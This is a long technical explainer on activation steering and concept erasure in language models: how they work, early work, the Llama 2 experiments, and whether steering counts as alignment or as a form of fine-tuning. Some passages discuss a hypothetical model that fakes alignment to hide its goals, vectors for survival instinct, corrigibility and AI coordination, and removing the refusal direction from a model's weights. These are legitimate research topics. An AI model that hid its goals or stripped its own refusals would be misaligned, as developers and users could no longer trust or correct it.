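# Whether activation steering and concept erasure count as alignment interventions

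## How steering and concept erasure work, and what is in dispute

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering the numbers the model computes while it runs. In the most common form, a researcher finds a list of numbers that corresponds to some trait, such as flattery or a readiness to refuse requests, and adds it to the model's internal state as the model produces each word. The weights, the billions of values set during training, do not change. Concept erasure also alters the internal state, but it does so to remove information about a chosen concept, such as the gender of a person in a text, so that the information can no longer be recovered from that state.

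Both techniques grew largely out of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and researchers disagree about what they are good for. Some see steering as a way to align models, or make them behave as their developers intend, that competes with fine-tuning. Others think it is a small, restricted form of fine-tuning. Still others value it mainly as a research tool. They change one internal quantity and observe the output to learn things about the model that ordinary testing would miss.

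### What a language model computes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write this as an update in which x leaves a layer as

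x + A(x) + F(x + A(x)),

where A stands for attention and F for the feed-forward network. (The formula leaves out a step that rescales the vector before each part reads it.) The running vector is the residual stream, and an activation is the list of numbers the model computes for a token at a given layer. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

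Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so anything a researcher adds at layer 15 stays in the sum in later layers unless one of them cancels it. Attention can also carry the effects of that addition to later tokens.

Developers mostly shape behaviour by means other than steering and erasure. Prompting, for example, changes the text the model receives without changing its weights. That text can include instructions, examples, or a standing message that comes before every conversation.

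Fine-tuning trains a model further. The developer gives it examples to imitate or scores its answers by preference or reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the desired answers more likely.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few numbers. It freezes the original weight matrices and learns an addition to them that is the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train about 16.8 million. A steering vector for one layer of a model of that width has 4,096 numbers.

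### Adding a direction and removing one

Nearly everything in this field builds on two operations. Write h for an activation, v for a steering vector and a for the steering strength, the number that multiplies the vector. Addition is

h' = h + a·v.

Removal, for a vector v of length one, is

h' = h − (v·h)v.

Here v·h is the dot product: multiply the matching entries and sum them. It measures how far h extends along v.

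In a two-dimensional example, let v be (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let h be (2, 1). Their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so h extends 2 units along v. Removal subtracts 2v, which is (1.2, 1.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this result with v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing along v remains. Addition at strength 3 adds 3v, which is (1.8, 2.4), to the original h and gives (3.8, 3.4), which extends 5 units along v. Neither operation changes the part of h at right angles to v, which is (0.8, −0.6).

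Suppose a second token has the activation (−1, 2), which extends 1 unit along v. Adding v at strength 3 brings the first token to 5 units and the second to 4, so the gap between them is unchanged. Removal brings both to 0. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount whatever the text, while removal subtracts however much each activation extends along v, which erases any difference between tokens in that direction. Subtracting a vector at a fixed strength is therefore not equivalent to removal, because subtracting 2v would bring the first token to 0 but the second to −1.

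Addition also makes the activation longer. The original h has length 2.24 and the steered one 5.10, which the later layers may rarely have received in training. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, report that several groups therefore shrink the steered activation back to a normal length to protect text quality. In the example, this gives about (1.67, 1.49). Its component along v is 2.19, only slightly more than before steering, but its direction has changed because the component at right angles to v has fallen from 1 to 0.44.

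Steering requires choosing where and when to intervene. *Implementing activation steering*, a tutorial from a 2023 training programme for alignment researchers, describes the procedure as choosing a layer and a component within it, defining a vector, and adding that vector as the model runs. Researchers often choose the residual stream of a middle layer. Some steer at every token the model generates, while others steer only at the last token of the prompt, hoping the effect will carry forward. Wehner and colleagues observe that steering at every token can have more effect but also do more damage to the model's abilities. An operator can switch the vector on for one request and off for the next.

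### Why one direction might be enough

Steering and concept erasure both treat a trait as a direction in the space of activations. This is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks encode many features (properties of a text such as its sentiment, language or truth) as directions, and that the distance along a direction gives the strength of the feature. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all of them are. Steering requires only that the weak version hold for the trait being steered.

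Even then, calling a feature a "direction" can be a stronger or weaker claim. Braun lists several properties that a feature direction may or may not have, and users of steering would like to rely on each of them. If the same direction serves in every context, a vector found on one sort of prompt will work on another. If moving further along it always gives more of the trait, users can control the amount of the trait by adjusting the steering strength. If directions for different traits are at right angles, changing one trait leaves the others unchanged.

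In the worked example, suppose the model encodes a second trait along (1, 0). Because that direction is not at right angles to v, adding 3v also raises the second trait from 2 to 3.8 as a side effect. A trait along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v, would have stayed at 1. Braun thinks the strong hypothesis is almost certainly false for current language models, but that directions with only some of these properties are often good enough for steering.

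### Where the vector comes from

The most common method starts from contrasting examples. A researcher who wants a vector for flattery might collect a few hundred questions and pair each with a flattering answer and a plain one. The researcher runs the model on both versions and records the activation at a chosen layer and token, often the last token. Subtracting the average activation for the plain versions from the average for the flattering ones gives a mean-difference vector.

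Suppose two pairs in two dimensions have flattering activations (4, 3) and (2, 5) and plain activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), respectively. The averages are (3, 4) and (0, 0), so the vector, which is their difference, is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives the (0.6, 0.8) used above. Strengths from different papers are often not comparable because some papers divide by the length and others don't, and strength 1 with the raw vector equals strength 5 with the unit vector. The differences within each pair are (3, 2) and (3, 6), and their average, (3, 4), points in a different direction from both.

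How well the vector isolates the trait depends on what else differs between the two sets. One popular format asks a question with two answers, labelled A and B, and contrasts the activations at the chosen letter. If the flattering answer is always A, the vector will partly encode the letter, so the order has to be random, as Wehner and colleagues point out. Pairs that differ only in the trait isolate it better than two unrelated sets of text.

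There are other ways to get a direction from the same activations. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts which set an activation came from, and use its weights as the vector. Another is to take the direction along which the pairwise differences vary most. Wehner and colleagues relay Im and Li's objections that a probe gives a direction but not how far to move along it, and that the direction of greatest variation may not lead from the plain examples to the flattering ones.

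Researchers can also train a steering vector using the model's output. They freeze the model's weights, add a vector of adjustable numbers at some layer, and run the model on a set of prompts. A loss function then scores the result. It may reward a high probability for a given answer or, as in work by Cao and colleagues that Wehner and colleagues describe, a preference for a desired answer over an undesired one. Gradient descent adjusts the vector in small steps over many examples to improve the score. The loss can include a penalty for disturbing the model's other predictions. The method works like fine-tuning, except that only the vector is trained, and one side of the dispute draws on this similarity. In an early attempt in 2022, Subramani and colleagues trained a separate vector for each input, and those vectors did not carry over to new inputs. Later methods train one vector across many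 inputs.

Sparse autoencoders can find steering directions without a researcher first choosing a trait. A model seems to encode more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, so any single entry of an activation tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to separate these features. From a very large number of activations, it learns to rewrite each one as a much longer list in which only a few entries are nonzero, and then to rebuild the original from that list. Each entry represents a feature with its own direction in the model's activation space. A researcher finds out what a feature stands for by examining the texts that activate it most, usually with another language model reading them, or by turning the feature up and watching the output. The feature's direction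 can then serve as a steering vector.

The drawback is that researchers are limited to the features the autoencoder happens to find, which may not include one for honesty, for example. Wehner and colleagues also cite a result by Durmus and colleagues that the contexts in which a feature is active do not always predict what it does when someone amplifies it. Researchers therefore still need to test whether a feature with a plausible label steers the model as expected.

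### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure changes a model's activations and is meant to prevent a chosen concept from being recovered from them, for example by a classifier. The simplest method is to remove a single direction, but this may fail because the concept can leave traces along other directions. Erasure methods therefore use labelled examples to compute a larger transformation of the activation. Nullspace projection, for instance, multiplies the activation by a matrix that cancels the directions probes would use to detect the concept. The usual goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can recover the concept from the altered activations better than a constant guess would. Linear guardedness has its own mathematical theory and concerns what linear predictors can recover, whereas steering aims to change what the model does. After a successful erasure, a model may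 behave much as before if it made little use of the concept or used it in a form that linear predictors miss.

### Early work

The vector arithmetic behind steering is older than large language models. Around 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". By 2022, Subramani and colleagues were training vectors to make language models produce particular sentences.

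In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which requires no training. They recorded the activations of GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, on the words "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the second set from the first. They then multiplied the difference by five and added it at an early layer while the model continued the words "I hate you because". The continuations became affectionate. They also spent an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French, but didn't find one. Later researchers averaged over many pairs instead of using just one, which Wehner and colleagues report gives better vectors.

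Li and colleagues, also in 2023, introduced inference-time intervention to make a model's answers more truthful. They trained probes on individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, and shifted the activations of only the heads whose probes predicted truthfulness well. They reasoned that a narrower intervention should disturb the model less.

The same year, Zou and colleagues grouped such work under the name "representation engineering" and divided it into reading representations, which means finding how a model encodes a concept, and controlling them. Braun recounts that they presented this as a top-down alternative to reverse-engineering a network neuron by neuron. Wehner and colleagues describe one application in which the model was told to be honest or to lie. The difference in activations gave an honesty direction, which then guided the training of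 a LoRA. The programme therefore included weight changes almost from the start, and the word "steering" has never clearly distinguished its methods from fine-tuning. The field grew quickly. The survey by Wehner and colleagues covers more than 130 papers, and they put the previous year's output at over 100.

### What "alignment intervention" can mean

An alignment intervention is a change made to a model so that it behaves as its developers intend. Much of the disagreement about steering comes from people using different standards for what counts as an alignment intervention.

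On the most lenient reading, a method counts as an alignment intervention if it changes a model's behaviour in the intended way. A steering vector that makes a model flatter its users less often on a set of test questions would count. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda drawn up with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, notes that scientists do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, and that much research therefore uses a similar definition of alignment, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

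A developer with a product to ship needs more than evidence that a steering vector works. If one sentence in the prompt reduces flattery just as much, or a short round of fine-tuning reduces it further and better preserves the model's other abilities, the developer has no reason to use the vector. On this reading, steering counts as an alignment intervention when a developer would use it instead of training or alongside it. The answer can change with the task, the budget and whether the developer needs to switch the effect on and off.

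Under the most demanding reading, the effect must be reliable in conditions nobody has tested, such as long conversations, a language the examples did not cover, a model acting as an agent with access to files and email, or attacks by a user who wants the old behaviour back. The Singapore agenda gives this property a separate name, robustness, and defines it as continuing to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. Many people who worry about advanced AI mean something like it when they say "alignment", because no test can safely reproduce the situations that worry them most.

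A method can meet either of these standards without meeting the other. A developer might reasonably add a steering vector as one safeguard among several without trusting it in new conditions. Ordinary safety training does not clearly meet the strictest reading either. The Singapore agenda cites a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 production AI systems. It would therefore be unfair to fail steering on that reading while passing safety training. The useful comparison under that reading is how often, and how unpredictably, each method fails outside the conditions that produced it.

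Steering used for auditing need not meet any of these standards. A vector that stops a model from treating a test as a test can be useful to an evaluator even if no one would leave it in the released product.

### Where surveys file steering

Recent surveys and agendas classify steering differently, partly because they use different criteria. Wehner and colleagues classify by purpose. They treat representation engineering as a class of methods for controlling behaviour, with prompting and fine-tuning as its natural competitors. They look forward to its practical use once it is more reliable and works better on long texts and with several concepts at once.

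Zhang and colleagues start from interpretability and divide the work into stages. Diagnosis locates the components responsible for a behaviour, and steering is the intervention that follows. They group applications into three families, which are improving alignment, improving capability and improving efficiency. In this scheme, steering is a general way of modifying models, as useful for multilingual performance as for safety.

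Singapore AISI's agenda follows the order of an engineering project, from specifying a system to designing it to verifying that it meets the specification. Training methods and unlearning come under design. Intervening on internal representations of harmful concepts, such as deception or malice, comes under verification, along with other work on understanding what a system is doing. According to the agenda, it is unclear how far new interpretability techniques can compete with simple baselines. But it lists both diagnostics and editing as things these techniques might improve, so placing them under verification does not limit them to inspection.

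The annual Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety classifies steering in several ways. Its *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists "activation engineering" as a "lightweight, interpretable supplement to fine-tuning". *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) counts steering vectors, along with probes, among the monitoring and control tools that researchers can build quickly for concrete safety problems. Steering also appears outside the interpretability chapter, in *Inference-time* (2025), which gives the general approach as "Engineering". That entry lists conditions that would have to hold for steering to make models safe, including that alignment is "a superficial feature" and that tuning for what developers want also steers models away from what they do not want. Its target is the average case, which is well short of what the strictest reading of "alignment intervention" would require.

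## The case that steering is an alignment technique

Several of the researchers who developed steering hoped to use it to align models. Alex Turner, who had led the work on activation addition, gave an early and full statement of this view in his blog post *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* (2024). He reported that a steering vector changed the behaviour of one of Meta's Llama 2 models more than fine-tuning on the same data did. He hoped developers would add steering to their standard alignment pipelines. He later added a note to that passage, "I was wrong!", and he and Mark Kurzeja report that steering vectors for Google's Gemini models did not beat improved prompts. But his reasons for thinking that steering does something fine-tuning can't do are worth examining separately from that result.

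### Using machinery the model already has

In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) start from the claim that prompting and fine-tuning do not bring out everything a model can do. A model might learn to write eloquently from some texts and to do mathematics from others. They suggest that if no training text combined the two, there may be no prompt that gets the model to produce eloquent mathematics, while steering might activate both abilities at once. They offer this as a possibility, not an experimental result.

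In the 2024 post, Turner argues that a steering vector can still draw a signal from the same data after fine-tuning has extracted all it can. When a developer fine-tunes a model to choose answer A over answer B, standard training raises the score for A in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives A. The push is 0.4 at p = 0.6 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99, so further training on the question barely changes a model that is nearly certain of A. To compute a steering vector, a researcher instead runs the model once with A already written as the answer and once with B, then subtracts one activation from the other. The two activations can differ a good deal even in a model that would never choose B.

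A commenter on the post at LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, tried to apply this to a model that hides bad goals and chooses A only to seem aligned. Training it further on A would reinforce the pretence. The activations after B might reflect whatever reasons the model would have for choosing B, so steering towards B might lead it to reveal them. The commenter then asked why writing B into the prompt and letting the model continue wouldn't give the same information.

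Turner thought the example too complicated and replied with an analogy. A hungry person learns to turn towards the donut shop at an intersection, rather than towards the train station. Once they do it every time, rewarding that choice can teach them nothing more. But they want donuts more near the shop, where they can smell them, and less near the station. Subtracting the station mood from the shop mood and adding the difference to the person would make them want donuts more wherever they are. Turner suggested that steering likewise changes the model's "mood", so that it uses its existing machinery differently, while fine-tuning rewires that machinery. He called this explanation "possibly wrong".

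The argument establishes that a difference between the two activations can outlast fine-tuning, but not that adding the difference will do what the developer wants. Turner himself warns that a vector named after corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction) may not produce the kind of corrigibility the researchers had in mind. The argument also concerns a narrow kind of fine-tuning, on single-letter answers. A developer who has exhausted that method can train the model on whole written answers instead.

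Other supporters emphasise how little steering changes, since it adds a single vector, whereas even LoRA alters the weights. They compare it to flipping a flag in a program that the network already runs. After fine-tuning, a developer knows only that the model has learned some unknown circuit (a group of components that together carry out a computation) that fits the data. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the developer knows that the model has learned no new circuits. However, the vector flips only one flag if its direction represents a single thing inside the model, which supporters acknowledge is an assumption.

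### Practical advantages

Steering is easy to undo. An operator who stops adding the vector gets the original model back, without having to store a second set of weights. The operator can also adjust the strength from one request to the next, although this gives less control than it seems to. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that adding a fixed vector doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present, so the result depends on the model's starting state as well as the strength.

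Steering also needs little data, and the first demonstrations used only a single pair of words. Turner cites a comparison by Liu and colleagues on the model Falcon-7B, in which a vector computed from a set of demonstrations reduced toxic output more than a LoRA did. A sceptic commenting on an earlier post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, had predicted that steering would gain about as much from each example as normal training or a simple variant of it. Turner replied that the Llama 2 results showed steering gained more.

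A related claim is that steering takes little compute. Because the vector is the same for every token, a developer can add it to one of the model's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, so steering doesn't slow the model down. Computing the vector is also quick, but so is fine-tuning a small model. In the Llama 2 experiments, computing a vector took about five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on a single behaviour took about ten minutes on two, or four times as much processor time.

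These properties suggest that steering could be useful after a model is released. A developer who finds the model misbehaving could collect a few examples, compute a vector the same day and apply it while preparing a proper retraining. Turner and Kurzeja got disappointing results on Gemini but remained enthusiastic about conditional steering, which applies a vector only to requests that meet some condition, for what they call "targeted loss mitigation". Their Gemini experiment did not test this use, which remains a hope for future work.

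### The Llama 2 experiment

Much of the early evidence for these claims comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), which tested steering on the chat versions of Llama 2. Meta had already trained these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between answers to guide training. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is the paper's name for steering with a mean-difference vector computed from many pairs.

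Each of their pairs used the same two-option question, ending once with each answer letter. Some questions came from an existing Anthropic collection, and they generated others with other language models. They added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. In the first version of the paper, steering worked best at layers 15 to 17, and they used layer 15.

The comparison with fine-tuning concerned sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The team trained one copy of Llama 2 7B Chat to choose the sycophantic answer to multiple-choice questions and another to choose the honest answer. They trained each copy for a single pass through the same questions they had used to produce the steering vector. According to Turner's post, they trained only the layer where they added the vector. Both copies then chose the intended answer on at least 95% of new questions,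 so the training had worked in that format.

The real test was whether either method would affect free-form answers. The team asked questions without listing any options, for instance whether it is a good idea to pretend to like a friend's dress, and had another model, Claude 2, judge whether each reply put agreeableness ahead of truth. Turner's post gives these rates of sycophantic answers:

| | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
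|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

The vector alone raised the rate by 14 points, fine-tuning alone by 4.5, and the two together by 24.5, more than the sum of their separate effects. Turner reasoned that if both methods did the same thing to the model, the vector would have had much less effect after fine-tuning. He cautioned that this was one data point and that he expected combined effects to generally fall slightly short of the sum.

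Rimsky and colleagues presented the final version in August 2024 at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, where it won an Outstanding Paper Award. It extends the fine-tuning comparison to seven behaviours, with 50 test questions for each. The vectors were each built from 290 to 1,000 pairs and applied at layer 13, and GPT-4 scored the free-form answers from 0 to 10. The results are more mixed than the post's. Steering added to the effect of fine-tuning in both directions for three of the seven behaviours. Sycophancy scores stayed near zero, and adding the vector no longer increased sycophancy on top of fine-tuning.

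The fine-tuning may explain part of that change. In the final version, the copy trained towards sycophancy chose the intended letter on only 44% of new two-option questions, worse than guessing, so the vector had no successful fine-tuning to build on for this behaviour. Rimsky and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise the fine-tuning.

On the multiple-choice tests, they report the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. "Down" and "up" are the directions in which they tried to move it:

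| Behaviour | Unmodified | Steered down | Fine-tuned down | Steered up | Fine-tuned up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Corrigibility | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Survival instinct | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
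| Sycophancy | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Refusal | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Fine-tuning moved the model further in the intended direction than steering did for six of the seven behaviours, whether the aim was to increase or decrease the behaviour. This is unsurprising, since fine-tuning trained the model on this kind of question, so any advantage for steering has to lie in how well its effect carries over to other formats. Sycophancy fell whether Rimsky and colleagues added the vector or subtracted it. The effects of steering and fine-tuning did not always combine here, either. Adding the refusal vector raised the unmodified model's score from 0.74 to 0.89, but after fine-tuning against refusal it raised the score only from 0.00 to 0.02.

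They also looked for effects beyond the behaviours themselves. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the average score of the 13-billion-weight (13B) model from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the score to 0.57, an effect they describe as small. A vector against hallucination worked well on the 7B model, though it made the model refuse some legitimate questions. Its results on the 13B model were erratic.

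### The dispute in the comments

Before these results, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had questioned whether steering could do anything that fine-tuning couldn't. He guessed that Meta hadn't trained Llama 2 against obvious sycophancy, and that doing so would fix the problem. A commenter on Turner's post argued that the data had proved Greenblatt right. Fine-tuning alone cut the sycophancy rate from 8% to 2%, and subtracting the steering vector as well left it at 2%.

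Turner replied that he had predicted the benefits would stack, but that both methods had brought sycophancy too close to zero for the test to show whether they stacked. He offered to repeat it on harder questions. He also edited the post to stop singling out Greenblatt, whose comment had been only about reducing sycophancy. The final paper's sycophancy scores were also near zero, so it did not settle whether the benefits stack.

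So the experiment showed stacking for sycophancy only when steering increased it, which no developer wants. The commenter suspected that the two directions differ because a model can become more sycophantic in many more ways than it can become less so. If so, a large increase is weak evidence of how much steering could reduce sycophancy. The result is still some evidence for Turner's claim about mechanism, since the vector changed free-form answers in a way that training on letters had not.

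Other readers questioned whether the fine-tuning was a fair comparison. It taught the model which letter to choose, but the test used written replies, and a developer who wanted honest replies would train on those. One reader observed that a mean-difference vector weights each pair equally, while fine-tuning gives more weight to answers the model found unlikely. Under the formula above, an answer at probability 0.2 gets four times the weight of one at 0.8. The reader thought that equalising the weights might give fine-tuning some or most of steering's advantage. Another suggested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer of a pair over the other and so, like steering, uses both sides of the contrast. The experiment did not include equal weighting or DPO.

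The comparison with prompting was weaker still. The team used few-shot prompts, which show the model a few examples of the desired behaviour before the question. On the 13B model, these prompts increased sycophancy more than the vector did, but the prompts meant to reduce it seem to have increased it slightly, which suggests a problem with the prompts. One commenter argued that a few non-sycophantic answers give a model no indication that sycophancy is the point, and that a plain instruction not to be sycophantic would be a better test. One of the researchers agreed that nobody had optimised the prompts, and added that every condition, including the baseline, included an instruction to be "helpful, honest and concise", which made the results harder to interpret. The final paper uses explicit instructions instead, such as telling the model to think for itself and always be truthful.

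### Steering as a form of adaptation

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) make a more recent argument for steering that depends less on any single experiment. In *From Weights to Activations*, they contend that steering, like fine-tuning and prompting, is a way of adapting a model after its initial training. They define adaptation as any systematic method that "reliably modifies model behavior to meet new requirements". By that definition, changes to the weights, the prompt or the activations can all count. They compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to changing where the model starts in it, and steering to deflecting the path it takes.

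One paper proposes eight criteria for comparing adaptation methods. A method is reliable if its effect is stable across repeated trials and varied inputs within a domain, and it generalises if the effect extends to settings absent from training. It is specific if it changes the target behaviour without affecting the rest of the model, and composable if developers can combine several adaptations without interference. The other criteria are computational efficiency, data efficiency, usability and reversibility. In the paper's ratings, + means that published work commonly demonstrates the property, − means that it consistently reports a problem, and 0 means that the evidence is mixed or scarce.

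| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Mean-difference steering | Trained steering | Sparse-autoencoder steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalisation | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | 0 | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Composability | + | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
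| Usability | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + | + |

Mean-difference steering rates better than full fine-tuning, the most resource-intensive kind, on six criteria and worse only on generalisation. These ratings include RLHF in full fine-tuning. Steering's advantage over LoRA is much smaller. It rates better on specificity, data and usability, but worse on generalisation and composability. The two rate equally well on reliability and computation, and LoRA is just as reversible because a developer can remove the added matrices.

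Ostermann and colleagues ran no new experiments and call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive". Some of the ratings rest on little evidence. For the reliability of mean-difference steering, they cite work by Turner and Rimsky, which they note used test data similar to the data that produced the vectors. For specificity, they cite a loss of 2 to 4% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Turner reports some larger losses. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowers the average probability of a correct answer from 63% to 58%, and subtracting the hallucination vector lowers it to 57%. A developer would want to subtract both vectors. A knowledge test would also miss most changes in how a model behaves towards users.

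The positive ratings of trained steering for reliability and generalisation come mainly from a single 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues on reasoning, instruction-following and language-understanding tasks, so a developer can't infer from them whether a trained vector would keep a model honest. On composability, one of the works cited for combining steering vectors, by Ilharco and colleagues, instead added and subtracted differences between models' weights.

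Their advice on when to use each method is better supported. They recommend changing the weights for broad and lasting changes, prompting for quick experiments, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on context. They don't expect steering to make a model safe by itself. They write that it doesn't guarantee robustness or long-term stability and may interfere with what the model learned in safety training, so they recommend combining it with monitoring and verification.

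## The case that steering is a form of fine-tuning

Some researchers think the distinction between steering and fine-tuning is largely superficial, because many changes to a model's activations have an exact counterpart in its weights. On this view, steering is a small and unusual kind of fine-tuning, and developers should judge it as they would any other training method. Ostermann and colleagues instead treat the two as separate ways of adapting a model.

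### Rewriting a steering vector as a weight change

A transformer layer does most of its work in modules that multiply a vector by a matrix. Such a module takes an input x and outputs Wx + b, where W is its weight matrix and b its bias. If a researcher adds v to the output at strength a, the result is

Wx + b + a·v = Wx + (b + a·v).

Adding a fixed steering vector to a module's output is equivalent to changing the module's bias. The steered model and the edited one therefore give identical outputs on every input. If the module has no bias term, a developer can add one.

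Removal works in much the same way. To remove the part of an output along v, a researcher multiplies the output by I − vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix (which leaves every vector unchanged) and vvᵀ is the matrix of products of v's entries. For the vector (0.6, 0.8) from the first section, I − vvᵀ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). It turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), the same answer as before. A researcher can multiply W and b by this matrix once and save the results, and then doesn't need to edit the activations. Editing one module doesn't clear v from the residual stream, because other modules also write to the stream. *WAQS* (2026) summarises a method by Arditi and colleagues that therefore removes a direction, such as refusal, from every matrix that writes to the stream.

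A weight change can also be read as steering. The smallest possible LoRA, of rank one, adds to W the product of a column u and a row wᵀ. The module then outputs

(W + u·wᵀ)x + b = Wx + b + (w·x)u.

A rank-1 LoRA update adds (w·x)u to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input and u and w are learned vectors. This is steering along u at a strength of w·x. If w is (1, 0), the update adds 3u for the input (3, 1) and nothing for the input (0, 2). A rank-8 LoRA has eight such pairs of u and w.

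### How far the resemblance goes

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe steering vectors, LoRA and direct fine-tuning of a layer with one formula. Each method changes the weights W, the bias b or both, and a multiplier m sets the size of the change. They then checked whether the methods behave alike as m grows.

Each prompt has two matching answers, one showing a trait and one showing its opposite, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review. "Preference" is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. "Utility" depends on their sum, because a model producing incoherent text gives little probability to either answer. Suppose the glowing review has probability 0.06 and the scathing one 0.02. Preference is ln(0.06/0.02), or 1.10, and utility is ln(0.08/0.92), or −2.44. If stronger steering changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference rises to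 2.20 but utility falls to −4.60.

The experiments used two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and covered psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. All three methods gave similar curves. Preference rose roughly linearly while m was small, then flattened out. Utility peaked near m = 0 and fell on both sides. Xu and colleagues suggest that training confines activations to a limited region, and that a large push moves them outside it, where the later layers cannot process them reliably.

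Matching curves are weaker evidence than they seem that steering and fine-tuning are closely related. Almost any smooth change to a network has a proportional effect when it is small enough and garbles the text when it is large enough. Xu and colleagues also changed only the weights in the last matrix of the feed-forward network, so the fine-tuning they tested was already very similar to steering.

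A harder test is whether steering can reproduce what fine-tuning does to a model. Fine-tuning that changes a weight matrix W by ΔW shifts its product with an activation h by ΔW·h, whereas steering that changes h by Δh shifts the product by W·Δh. At least for small changes, steering can imitate fine-tuning wherever it can make the two shifts equal. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare these shifts for the type of feed-forward network found in most current models. They find that steering the network's input leaves out the effect of changing its final matrix, which steering its output can supply. Steering the output still misses what fine-tuning does through attention and the part of the residual stream that bypasses the feed-forward network. In a Llama model, the feed-forward output made up only 40 to 70% of the size of a layer's total output.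 They therefore steer the residual stream after the whole layer.

On average, the steering method that Adila and colleagues trained came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training only 0.04% as many parameters, and it beat LoRA. The method uses a small function that computes a different addition for each activation, rather than a fixed vector. The result therefore shows how well steering can match fine-tuning once it has become much more like fine-tuning, and it is little evidence about how well a mean-difference vector would do.

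They also prove that the two methods are not interchangeable. A layer outputs x + F(x), where x is the input and F(x) is what the feed-forward network adds. Changing the network's final matrix alters only F(x), while steering after the layer acts on the sum. For example, suppose x is a single number, F(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the layer should output the absolute value of x. It outputs −1 instead of 1 at x = −1, and 4 instead of 2 at x = 2. Rescaling F can't fix the first error, because F(−1) is 0. Multiplying the sum can't fix both, because the first needs a factor of −1 and the second a factor of 0.5. Multiplying F by −2 and then the sum by −1 fixes both. In their experiments, training weights and steering together beat the better of the two methods alone by up to 3.8%, provided a constraint kept them from learning the same thing.

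In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) convert fine-tuning into steering vectors. They take several LoRAs, each trained for one behaviour. In effect, they turn each LoRA on very slightly, measure how fast the activations at some layer change, and average that rate over many prompts to get a steering vector. Vectors from different LoRAs can be added together.

Converting a LoRA into a steering vector introduces two kinds of error, and Kunda and colleagues bound each. The first arises because activations may not move in a straight line as the LoRA's strength rises. For a given curvature, the bound on this error grows with the square of the strength. The second arises because the LoRA moves activations differently on different prompts, and a single vector can only average over those differences. They also combine LoRAs in a way that reduces the curvature, which makes the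 resulting vectors more accurate. They report that their vectors control single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods.

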